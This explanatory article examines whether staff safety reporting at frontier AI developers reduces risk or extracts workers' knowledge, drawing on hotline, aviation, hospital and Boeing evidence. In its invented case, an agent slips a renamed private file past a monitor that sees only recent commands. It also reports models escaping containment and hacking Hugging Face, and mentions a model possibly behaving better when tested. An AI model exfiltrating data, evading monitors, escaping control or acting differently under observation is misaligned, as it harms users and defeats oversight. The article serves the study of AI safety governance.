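# Internal safety reporting by staff at AI developers: does it reduce risk or extract workers' knowledge?

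## What internal risk reporting at an AI developer is

Internal risk reporting is the practice of workers telling their company about hazards in its products or conduct. At an AI developer, the hazard might be a model that gives out dangerous instructions, a gap in a safety test, or a decision to release a product before testing is finished. A *safety report* is a worker's statement to the employer that a system, practice or decision may cause harm, whether or not it breaks a law. An *internal channel* is a route the company set up for such reports, such as a hotline or a named officer. Both are part of *worker voice*, which means any way workers try to influence their employer's decisions, alone or together, without leaving. Most of the argument about AI concerns *frontier developers*, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google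 DeepMind.

### What staff can see

People in different roles at a frontier developer see different parts of the hazard. Researchers work with models months before the public does, and with some that are never released. Engineers know which monitoring tools run in practice and which exist mainly in design documents. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and try to break their safeguards, know what a test left out for lack of time. Security staff know who could copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Policy staff draft the company's public safety commitments and may attend meetings where managers weigh them against a launch date. Contractors label training data, review disturbing outputs or probe models on behalf of an outside firm, and may see a bad output before any employee does.

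Most public information about an AI developer's practices still comes from the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which graded 14 major developers on public disclosure. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use. Those scores are two years old, and disclosure laws have arrived since. Even so, someone who reads a published safety evaluation may not learn how long the outside testers had with the model or who paid them, which the developer's own evaluators know.

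Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, sort AI workers by position instead of job title. *Designers* build or apply the technology. *Trainers* feed it data, fill in where it fails, or work under its control, as rideshare drivers do. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan concede that both kinds of labour matter equally to the finished system, but they keep the split because it reflects differences in power. Trainers are more likely to be harmed by the algorithm, and companies often treat them worse. Ethicists, whom companies hire to look for harms, are a somewhat separate group with recognised expertise but also an employer to satisfy.

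### Where a concern can go

Staff raise most concerns first with a line manager or in ordinary project meetings. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends this route for safety concerns because resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". The people already working on a problem are usually best placed to judge it. But the manager may be responsible for the decision that the report calls into question.

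A hotline lets staff report concerns without going through their manager. It takes reports by telephone or web form, often anonymously, and usually sends them to a compliance or legal department. OpenAI's Compliance team runs its hotline, the Integrity Line. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses, a forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) interprets the anonymous channel's terms as seeming to let research partners and outside evaluators use it too.

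An ombudsperson is a neutral listener outside the chain of command who advises and mediates in confidence but usually has no power to give orders. OpenAI's list of reporting routes does not include one. A board contact is a director or board committee that hears from staff. In principle this lets a report bypass the executives, but much depends on who decides which reports reach the board. At OpenAI, Compliance and company experts decide whether to send a report to the board's Safety and Security Committee. A safety committee hears reports as a group and may include worker representatives.

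*Whistleblowing* is disclosure by an insider of a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, either inside the company or outside it, such as a regulator or the press. A call to a hotline and a leak to a newspaper can both count, though the legal risks differ greatly. A *protected disclosure* is one for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. *Retaliation* is any penalty for having reported, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. Whistleblower laws have mostly concerned breaches of law, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company may take an obvious risk without breaking any law, for example by releasing a model without following its own safety protocol. New statutes now cover some such cases.

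Resignation is the last route. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished between leaving an organisation that is getting worse (*exit*) and trying to change it from within (*voice*). The possibility of exit gives managers a reason to listen, but when the most critical people leave, fewer remain to speak up. The podcast host Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, attributes much of the past influence of staff objections to AI companies' fear that hiring and keeping talent will become harder if their staff conclude that they work for "the bad guys".

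### One report, from first suspicion to reply

In an invented case, a frontier developer is about to release an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. A second program, the monitor, checks each of the agent's commands and is meant to block any that would send a customer's private files to an outside address. In the release test, the monitor blocked 398 of 400 such commands. No task in that test lasted longer than half an hour.

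A tester leaves the agent running overnight on six-hour jobs. In the morning, one log seems too quiet, so she reads it line by line. She finds that the agent renamed a private file in the first hour and uploaded it under the new name in the fifth. The monitor checks only the most recent 200 commands. By the fifth hour, those commands no longer included the renaming, and nothing in them showed that the upload was forbidden. She repeats the job 20 times, and the monitor misses the upload in 7 of those runs.

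Reporting a problem is a separate step from noticing it. For example, an employee notices a problem after the release test has passed, with the launch nine days away. She could be wrong about the cause, but she writes to her manager anyway and includes the logs, the settings and her best guess.

Somebody then has to decide whether the report describes an ordinary bug, a safety concern, a breach of policy, or a disagreement about how much testing is enough. The category affects how the company handles the report. At OpenAI, an intentional breach of the company's AI safety policies counts as misconduct, and a credible allegation of it goes to an investigator who gathers documents and interviews people. A worry that a safeguard is too weak counts as an AI safety concern and gets a review, which OpenAI expressly does not consider a formal investigation. The reviewers ask whether the right decision-makers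 are acting on sufficient information. The tester's report would probably get the review, unless it turned out that someone had known about the gap and deliberately skipped a test that company policy required.

Engineers still have to investigate, in the everyday sense of the word. They rerun the tester's jobs, confirm the cause and check how far the problem extends. They find out whether the failure needs six hours or only 200 commands, which a fast agent might get through in forty minutes, and whether older products use the same monitor. They also ask the tester how she knew where to look.

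Someone with authority over the launch then decides whether to delay it, cap all jobs at half an hour, require a fix first, or ship the product and accept the risk. The tester probably isn't present for this decision. Suppose the company chooses to fix the problem. The engineers give the monitor a running record of every file the agent has touched, and they add six-hour jobs to the release test. Someone should then tell the tester what the company decided and why. Without a reply, she can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or dismissed it, and she has little basis for deciding whether to take the matter further. *Follow-up* means everything that happens after the report arrives, from the first acknowledgement to this reply.

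### Who decides, and who may claim a say

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan compress the sequence into three steps. *Identification* covers both noticing and reporting a harm. In the *governance decision*, the company decides whether its existing rules cover the harm and what to do about it. Management typically controls this step and may consult ethicists. In the *response*, the harm is treated, and trainers might relabel data or designers might alter the product. If workers and managers still disagree, the response can instead be whistleblowing or collective action, such as an open letter or a strike. The sorting, the investigation and the launch decision in the tester's case all fall within the governance decision. Grouping them loses detail but makes it easier to see that managers have the power to decide how to interpret and act on what workers report.

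The model is based on 25 collective actions over AI that the press reported between 2010 and 2020, out of more than 300 actions in the technology industry. This is nearly a sample of failures, because a report that managers accepted and quietly acted on produces no strike or news story. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often internal reporting works. They also skew towards disputes about purpose, and ten targeted specific corporate contracts. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan define harms as effects that arise even when a system is technically reliable. The tester's leaky monitor is a malfunction, so it doesn't quite meet that definition. But once the engineers have an imperfect fix, someone must decide how many missed uploads are acceptable, which is also a question of values, and the model then fits.

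Nedzhvetskaya and Tan find three grounds in their cases on which workers claim a say in such a decision. The first is *subjection*, the claim of people whom the system itself harms. In 2020 British Uber drivers sued in the Netherlands over the company's use of an algorithm to fire drivers, and brought together more than a thousand individual cases. The second is *control over the product of their labour*, which Microsoft employees claimed in 2018 when they urged the company not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract. The third is *proximate knowledge*, the understanding that comes from working on a system. In 1986 a group that included fourteen AT&T employees wrote to President Reagan that the software for his "Star Wars" missile defence would be too error-prone to run responsibly. They argued from experience that large programs always contain bugs and that nobody could fully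 test one of that size.

The tester's claim to a say in decisions rests on what she knows from working closely with the system. This is a strong reason to hear her but a weaker reason to give her a vote, because a manager can use her knowledge and still decide alone. A driver who has lost his job to an algorithm bases his claim on a grievance, which he cannot hand over to a manager in the same way.

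### Warning and know-how

Some of what the tester knows never appears in her report. *Tacit knowledge* is practical know-how that a person uses but has not written down and may find hard to state. For example, the tester has read hundreds of logs and could sense that one was too quiet, but she could not give anyone a rule for telling when a log is too quiet.

*Codification* turns such know-how into procedures, data or software that others can use without the person who held it. Data labelling does this on a large scale. A contractor marks thousands of answers as harmful or harmless, partly by feel, and the company uses her marks to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The company can then apply something like her judgement without her. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan describe a wider effect in benchmark datasets, the shared collections on which developers train and compare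 systems. They write that the choices trainers made when coding the data shape how AI systems handle abstract social concepts, and that those choices spread as more developers adopt the data.

So the same report can warn of a hazard and hand over know-how. The new six-hour jobs make the agent safer, and they also turn one tester's suspicion into a test that the company can run after she has left. On one view, this is what a safety channel is for, since customers keep their files, the company avoids an accident, and the tester has done her job well. On the other view, it is *knowledge extraction*, in which an employer codifies workers' knowledge for its own ends without giving them a matching share in the gains or the decisions. On this view, the company gains her knowledge and keeps her objection internal, while she gains no control over the launch. Codification alone cannot decide between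 these views, since any good safety procedure is somebody's know-how written down. They differ over what the tester gets in return, which may be a reasoned answer, protection from punishment, some power over the release, or nothing. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan are close to the critics on one point, holding that channels for dissent cannot function properly under the jurisdiction of a single institution and that outside arbitrators have to set and enforce the terms.

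### Why the question became pressing

Few people outside the field had reason to care about internal risk reporting before 2024, when current and former staff of frontier companies joined other researchers in an open letter that claimed a right to warn about advanced AI. The issue became urgent in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too fast. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned in September and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Workers took the demand for a pause to their top executives.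 Some formed groups across companies, including the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aimed to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

In October, three dismissed OpenAI employees alleged that the company had punished them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, citing Axios, reports that researchers and executives at the leading companies were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Their worries came partly from how in-house models behaved during testing, which almost no one but staff could observe.

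## The case that staff reports make development safer, and the evidence from other industries

Supporters of internal channels expect staff to notice many of a model's hazards first, because they work with it long before the public does. If reporting is easy and safe, the company should learn of problems sooner and fix them more cheaply. The argument is plausible, but the AI industry is too young to have tested it. Most of the evidence comes from corporate hotlines, aviation and hospitals.

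### Why insiders' reports should help

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that a potentially catastrophic risk could emerge while a model is used only inside the company. A regulator who waits for the public to complain would learn of it late.

An early warning also makes problems easier to fix. The tester in the invented case caught the leaking agent before its launch, when engineers could still fix the monitor before customers were harmed. After a launch, they would have had to patch every product that used the monitor, and no patch would have brought back the customers' files. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that well-structured reporting systems reduce misconduct and can stop small problems from growing into crises. He also expects them to make staff more loyal.

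Outside testers could find some of the same faults, but they see only a sample of what a model does. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every thousand tasks. A tester who tries 400 tasks will miss the fault about two times in three, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 400 times is 0.67. More tests of the same kind would help catch that fault, but they would have done little to reveal the leaky monitor's weakness, which showed up only because someone left the agent running overnight.

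Bommasani and colleagues report that companies' terms of service often forbid outside safety research on their models. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work. But Bommasani and colleagues also think that developers alone cannot fully understand their own technology. Thousands of outsiders are willing to test it, many from backgrounds that are rare among a developer's staff, and they don't depend on the company for their pay. On this view, insiders and outsiders each notice problems that the other group misses.

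People make the argument for different reasons. Bommasani and colleagues mainly want the public and the government to be able to check what developers claim, an approach they call "trust but verify". A report that stays inside the company does little for that aim. AIWI wants internal channels to work well and campaigns for developers to publish their policies. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies. The developers have made their case mostly through actions, such as publishing these policies and, for Anthropic, supporting SB 53, a California law that protects some AI whistleblowers.

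Executives also have a selfish reason to want a good channel because, according to Transformer, staff who get a hearing inside the company are less likely to take their fears and documents elsewhere. But they worry that staff will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research for policymakers, adds that employees sometimes make mistaken reports because they misjudge a situation, and that a badly run procedure can discourage people from reporting at all.

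Supporters also claim that staff usually raise concerns with the company before they go outside, so an employer that listens will often hear the warning first. The best-known figures come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people whose tips lead to successful enforcement. It paid eight people in fiscal 2019, and seven of them had told the company, according to the SEC's *2019 Annual Report Whistleblower Program* (2019). For fiscal 2021, the law firm Jackson Lewis reports that about 60% of recipients were current or former insiders. Over 75% of those insiders, or a little under half of all recipients, had either raised the matter internally or known that people in the company were already aware of it. The figure doesn't show how many had raised it themselves. The SEC left this figure out of its fiscal 2022 report, an omission that *Going Darker* criticises, so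 outsiders can't tell from the SEC's reports whether the pattern has held.

AIWI also found that people went to their employer before going outside in most of the 22 AI and technology cases it studied, which it chose from more than 70. All of these samples include only people who eventually went outside, so they leave out everyone whose manager fixed the problem and everyone who gave up after the first attempt. Whether people go to their employer first may also depend on incentives. The US Justice Department now runs an award programme that gives credit only for reports of misconduct it doesn't already know about. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns companies that this makes staff more likely to go to the department without telling their employer.

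### Hotline use and later lawsuits

The largest body of evidence on internal reporting comes from hotline records. In 2020, accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, using data from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems to companies. NAVEX gave them access to 3 million records from 2004 to 2017, according to Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right*. *Whistleblower Hotlines* (Pelletier, 2019) describes the analysis as covering nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. The reports concerned anything from false accounts and theft to harassment and workplace safety. The researchers saw no names and none of the reports' text.

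Stubben and Welch scored firms on how actively they used their internal reporting systems, partly by the number of employee reports, and then tracked what happened to the firms. In early results, published in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), firms one standard deviation higher in use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. (If use follows a bell curve, a firm one standard deviation above average is in roughly the top sixth.) Over three years the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* quotes another draft, which gives first-year figures of 3.8% and 9.1%. The law firm Constantine Cannon, in its *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch*, also credits Welch with finding fewer and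 lower fines. Stubben and Welch found no sign that firms with more active systems had more tips made to regulators.

It is harder to know whether the hotlines caused any of this. Stubben and Welch considered whether serious trouble at a firm might produce both reports and lawsuits. But they found that firms with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, so this bias could only have hidden some of the benefit. Good management could bias the result the other way, because managers who advertise the hotline and take calls seriously may also give people fewer reasons to sue. Firms that used their hotlines more were also more profitable, and in a subsample of large firms, those with weaker corporate governance used theirs less. Both patterns would be expected if good management explained both the busier hotlines and the fewer lawsuits. A company could test the causal claim by introducing a hotline in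 randomly chosen branches, but Stubben and Welch had data only on firms that already had one.

Lawsuits are also an awkward measure of safety. A company that hears about harassment early might stop it, or might pay the victim to settle quietly. Either could reduce the number of lawsuits, but a quiet settlement doesn't protect other employees.

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, published in *The Accounting Review* in 2017, has a stronger design. It compares firms that faced whistleblower allegations with control firms that did not. Financial misreporting fell at the accused firms, and the drop lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. But the sample came from US government case files, so the authorities already knew about the complaints. The study is therefore better evidence for whistleblowing that involves the government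 than for hotlines that only reach a company's compliance department.

### Why a rising count can be good news

Stubben and Welch drew one lesson that managers tend to find strange, which is that more reports need not mean more problems. A simple formula explains why:

reports = hazards × share that someone notices × share of those that people report

A company with more hazards can receive fewer reports. For example, one AI developer might have 100 hazards, of which its staff notice 50 and report one in five, or 10. Another might have 40 hazards, of which its staff notice 30 and report four in five, or 24. Anyone who took fewer reports to mean fewer hazards would wrongly judge the first company safer. Likewise, if reports at one company double in a year, the hazards may have doubled, or the staff may have become twice as willing to report them.

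*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson's study of eight hospital units, compared staff survey answers about leadership and teamwork with the drug errors researchers had recorded in each unit. Edmondson expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had more on record. An observer who had not seen the error figures then spent time in the units and found large differences in how openly people talked about mistakes. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably more willing to reveal their errors. Her explanation remains an inference, because the study covered only eight units and nobody knew how many errors each had really made. Even so, the possibility that she was right means the raw error count can't be used to rank the units by safety.

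Workers keep quiet about problems for several reasons. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Edmondson listed oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Cristina Banks, another speaker, warned that rewarding workers for being accident-free can teach them not to report accidents. Reporting channels can also fail. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) cites a test of almost 250 firms in which one in five attempts to file a report met an obstacle such as a dead phone line. Even a legal duty to report may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues mention low compliance with the rules on reporting adverse reactions to vaccines.

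To know whether reports rose because there were more hazards or because staff became more open, a company needs a second measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak. Suppose auditors search a developer's logs and find 50 hazards, of which staff had already reported 10. The reporting rate is then about one in five. If a later audit finds that staff had reported half, some of the growth in reports came from greater openness. This estimate assumes that auditors and staff notice similar hazards, which they may not, but it is still far more useful to a board than the total number of hotline reports.

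### Aviation and the value of a neutral listener

US aviation built its reporting system after one airline's warning failed to reach another airline's pilots. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported the incident through United's internal programme, and United alerted its own pilots. TWA's pilots never got the warning, and about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

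The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. But pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the programme to the space agency NASA, which runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examine ASRS along with reporting systems in nine industries. They think NASA's role helped because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. They also note that a regulator may not want to invite reports that make it look bad.

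A pilot, controller or mechanic who sees or causes a hazard sends a report to NASA. Analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the name and other identifying details and, if the hazard looks serious, alert the people who can fix it.

The FAA may not use the report to penalise the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and the person had not broken the rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record. These protections don't restrain employers, so a pilot whose airline wants to punish her has to rely on other protections.

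People have sent ASRS more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that no other source had shown. This is good evidence that people will report to a neutral body, though weaker evidence that their reports reduced crashes. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but airlines also got better engines, training and cockpit warnings, and no one can observe how safe US flying would have been without ASRS.

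Having a neutral party receive reports is not enough by itself. The US railway regulator copied the system and also had reports sent to NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought the programme was ineffective.

Wei and Heim explain that a single system can rarely be used both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people who expect a fine will keep quiet. Punishment can still protect the public. They cite a study that found laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. ASRS gives up some of that deterrence to get more information.

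### Hospitals and reports that nobody uses

Hospitals had good reason to copy aviation's incident reporting. Most of their incidents are near misses or do no harm, so staff can learn from them without anyone being hurt. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and the rest caused none. Fear of lawsuits holds back reporting in hospitals too. In a survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court proceedings, though what they said may not match what they would do.

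David Bates, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, told the National Academies workshop that a recent study had found harm to one in four hospital inpatients. He said that parts of medicine that rely on spontaneous reports from staff had reduced harm less than he would like, and he had more hope for software that detects harm automatically. His remarks make it hard to cite hospitals as a success story, though they don't prove that reporting failed, because harm might have been higher without it.

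Carl Macrae, who had studied how airlines investigate incidents, argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that hospitals had copied aviation's collection of reports without its habits of investigation. Hospitals encouraged staff to report as much as possible and treated the totals as a measure of safety. An airline's safety staff are more likely to treat a report as a reason to investigate. They look for what the event reveals about the wider system, then get the people responsible to change it. A hospital that already has thousands of reports about falls needs someone with the time and authority to find out why patients on one ward keep falling, more than it needs further reports. Macrae knows both industries, but he compared their practices and did not run a trial. His argument does fit the tester's story, since her report would have achieved nothing if it had stayed in a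 database.

### Boeing, where staff did speak

Some warnings existed at Boeing, and the company had channels for them. Two of its 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor had given it a false reading.

A 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a 2015 email in which a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of one such sensor could affect MCAS. It also described Ed Pierson, a factory manager who urged his superiors in 2018 to stop the production line because tired workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Whether factory faults contributed to the crashes is still in dispute. The committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who checked aircraft designs on the FAA's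 behalf. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

In 2024 an expert panel assembled by the FAA on Congress's orders reported on Boeing's safety culture, after reading thousands of pages of company documents and interviewing more than 250 people. It found that senior managers and the rest of the staff saw the safety culture differently. Employees were unsure which reporting channel to use, and some doubted that the anonymous one was anonymous. Managers could end up investigating complaints from within their own chain of command, and people who reported a problem did not reliably hear back.

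Investigators who search a company's files after a disaster, as these inquiries did, will nearly always find someone who had worried about something. Nobody searches as hard at companies whose aircraft haven't crashed, so no one can say how often similar warnings turn out to be wrong or harmless. The survey is better evidence on this point because Boeing ran it before the crashes.

After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the company urged its staff to speak up. A few months later it announced that employee reports had risen by more than 500% and called this a sign of progress towards a healthy reporting culture. That may be right, but the increase could also mean that workers had found many more defects, or had begun reporting problems they had known about for years.

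### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

Much of aviation's reporting system would work at an AI developer. Staff could report near misses, such as a model that tried a forbidden action and failed, to a neutral body that removes their names. That body could then warn other companies, a warning TWA never got. AI engineers also have an advantage over pilots because they can often rerun an incident, as the tester did, while an airline can't rerun a near collision.

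The comparison is weaker for learning from past accidents. Airlines fly similar aircraft on similar routes every day, so analysts can recognise a pattern in hundreds of reports about one confusing landing approach. AI has had serious incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but few closely resemble one another. Developers also replace models quickly, and a lesson about one model may not hold for the next. Wei and Heim note that the field hasn't agreed on how to classify or investigate incidents. They also expect competition to make developers reluctant to share what they know, and they doubt that a system designed for one industry will suit general-purpose models that cause harm across many industries.

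People at AI companies also disagree about what counts as a hazard. Airlines all want to avoid flying into mountains, so they have reason to act on a report about a misleading chart. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that reporting systems work best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce. Where their interests differ, a company can deny that a problem is about safety. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that did so when US regulators investigated suspected defects, including one that later recalled cars for the same fault. If an AI researcher suspects that a model behaves better when it detects a test, colleagues may see only an odd result. No accident has occurred to settle the disagreement, and if one eventually does, it will be too late for the report to prevent it.

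AI researchers who report concerns are also in a different position from pilots. A pilot who writes to NASA is often reporting her own mistake and wants protection from the regulator. An AI researcher who objects to her company's plans has usually broken no rule and has more reason to fear her manager, whom an ASRS-style waiver would not restrain. Removing her name may not help much either if only four people ran the test she describes.

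The largest difference is in how companies treat a report that challenges a launch. If a tester finds a faulty monitor, engineers can replace it, and nearly everyone at the company is better off. If she says that the company doesn't understand the model well enough to release it, the company could lose months of revenue and a lead over competitors by accepting her report. The people who judge the report may be the ones who promised the launch date. At the National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford described a milder version, in which data scientists who worked closely with users had little authority in their team and so had to compromise on practices they considered important. Of the cases here, Boeing is the closest match, since Pierson also asked his superiors to stop something that the company badly wanted to continue. Stubben and Welch counted lawsuits and Edmondson counted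 drug errors, but neither study measured how often managers give up a launch date because an employee told them to.

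## The case that reporting extracts workers' knowledge, and the evidence for it

Supporters of internal channels worry that managers will ignore reports, but some critics, mostly people who study factory work, worry about how managers will use them. These critics argue that a company can learn what its staff know about a hazard, come to need those staff less, and still make every decision without them. Most of their evidence comes from car plants and machine shops, though they also have a 2026 case from Meta, an AI developer.

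### How managers collected what workers knew

Taylor (1911) gave the plainest description of knowledge extraction in *Principles of Scientific Management*, and he was in favour of it. He drew on years of timing factory work as an engineer, and observed that a works with 500 to 1,000 men might contain twenty or thirty trades. The men had learned these trades by watching and talking to each other, and almost nobody had written anything down. Foremen knew that their own skill fell far short of their men's combined knowledge. Taylor wanted managers to gather this knowledge and reduce it to "rules, laws, and formulae". Planners would then write out each man's task at least a day ahead, including how to do it and how long it should take.

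Taylor offered higher pay in return, usually 30% to 100% above the ordinary wage. In his best-known example, men at the Bethlehem Steel Company each loaded about 12.5 tons of pig iron a day for $1.15. A labourer whom Taylor called Schmidt agreed to load 47 tons for $1.85 and to do exactly what his supervisor told him, with "no back talk". His output rose by 276% and his pay by 61%, so the wage cost per ton fell from about 9 cents to about 4. Historians have found that Taylor embellished the story, but it shows what he considered a fair exchange.

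Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, criticised Taylor's programme in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that its core was the separation of conception from execution, so that managers planned the work and workers only carried it out. Once managers held the knowledge, they could dictate each step and hire cheaper people to follow their instructions. Braverman's book gave rise to *labour process theory*, a school of research on how employers control work and how workers respond. Later members of the school objected that he had said too little about workers' resistance and that many jobs had come to need more skill, but they continued to ask who plans the work.

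Some know-how is hard to put into a report. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. The tester in the invented case similarly had difficulty explaining why the log seemed too quiet.

The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka saw this as a problem that companies could solve. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1991), he described how Matsushita developed a home bread-making machine that at first made poor bread. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel until she noticed the distinctive way he stretched the dough. Engineers added ribs inside the machine to imitate it, and the product sold very well. Nonaka wanted to explain how a company turns tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge it can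 build on, and he did not ask what the baker should get in return.

The engineers who asked the tester how she had known where to look were doing much the same as Tanaka. If the company later gave her work to a cheaper contractor or an automated tester, her answer would have helped it do so.

### Keeping the objection inside

A related charge is that internal channels can contain dissent. They give a worker somewhere to take her objection and give the company a record of having listened, while regulators and the public may learn nothing. This can happen even if the company only files the objections and extracts no knowledge from them.

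Nedzhvetskaya and Tan see something similar when companies hire ethicists, because a company that oversees the ethicists' work controls how far they can use their expertise to criticise it. Staff protests can also end in a procedure that managers run. In June 2018, after months of employee protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, Google published AI principles. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan accept that written principles and formal reviews can make a company more accountable, but they doubt that a company can review itself objectively. Google's principles included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, but the employees whose protests had won it had no power to keep it, and the company dropped it in 2025.

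Containment is hard to prove because a worker who stops objecting may be satisfied or may have given up. Similarly, Stubben and Welch did not find more tips to regulators at firms with busier hotlines. Supporters of internal reporting could conclude that those firms fixed their problems, while critics could conclude that the hotlines kept regulators from learning about them.

### Why workers hide what they know

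Taylor understood that workers had good reason to keep their knowledge to themselves. He explained in *The Principles of Scientific Management* that most employers settled on a maximum that each class of worker ought to earn in a day. If an employer learned that a man could do more work, he would sooner or later make him do it for little or no extra pay. Workers therefore tried to keep employers "ignorant of how fast work can be done", and older men taught younger ones to do the same.

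Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. A good result today raises the standard for tomorrow, so people hide how well they could do. Suppose a factory pays 10 cents a piece and most men make 20 pieces a day, earning $2. One man finds a trick that lets him make 30 and earns $3. If the manager notices and cuts the rate to 7 cents, he earns $2.10, hardly more than before he found the trick, and everyone who doesn't know it earns $1.40. So his workmates have a strong reason to tell him to slow down.

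Taylor had an interest in portraying workers as idle, but the sociologist Donald Roy saw the same behaviour when he worked in a machine shop in the 1940s. *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (Roy, 1952) reports that men there held their earnings below $1.25 an hour because they expected managers to retime any job that paid more. Managers can now measure many jobs without the workers' cooperation. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients.

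Freeman and Lazear (1995) based a model on this fear in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*. A works council is an elected body of employees with a right to information and consultation. In Germany it also has a veto over some decisions. Most councils can't call strikes or negotiate wages.

In one part of the model, a company asks its staff how much pay they would give up for a benefit. Suppose some employees would give up $5,000 for better health insurance and others $1,000. If the first group answer honestly, the company can cut their pay by the full $5,000 and leave them no better off. So they claim to value the insurance at $1,000, and the company can't tell the groups apart. The company and the first group both lose, because both would have been better off with some larger package of insurance at a price between those figures. Freeman and Lazear conclude that a company that wants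 honest answers has to give workers some control over how it uses them, as a guarantee that management "will not extract the full surplus".

Freeman and Lazear also explain why a company may refuse. Let *x* be the council's power, *R(x)* the total gain shared by the company and its workers, and *τ(x)* the workers' share of it. Giving the council some power improves decisions and increases *R*, but too much reduces it. The workers' share keeps rising as *x* increases. A profit-seeking company chooses *x* to maximise its own part of the gain, (1 − *τ(x)*) × *R(x)*. The following invented figures, in millions of dollars, show the result.

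| Council's power | Total gain | Workers' share | Workers get | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Weak | 110 | 25% | 27.5 | 82.5 |
| Moderate | 120 | 40% | 48 | 72 |
| Strong | 110 | 55% | 60.5 | 49.5 |

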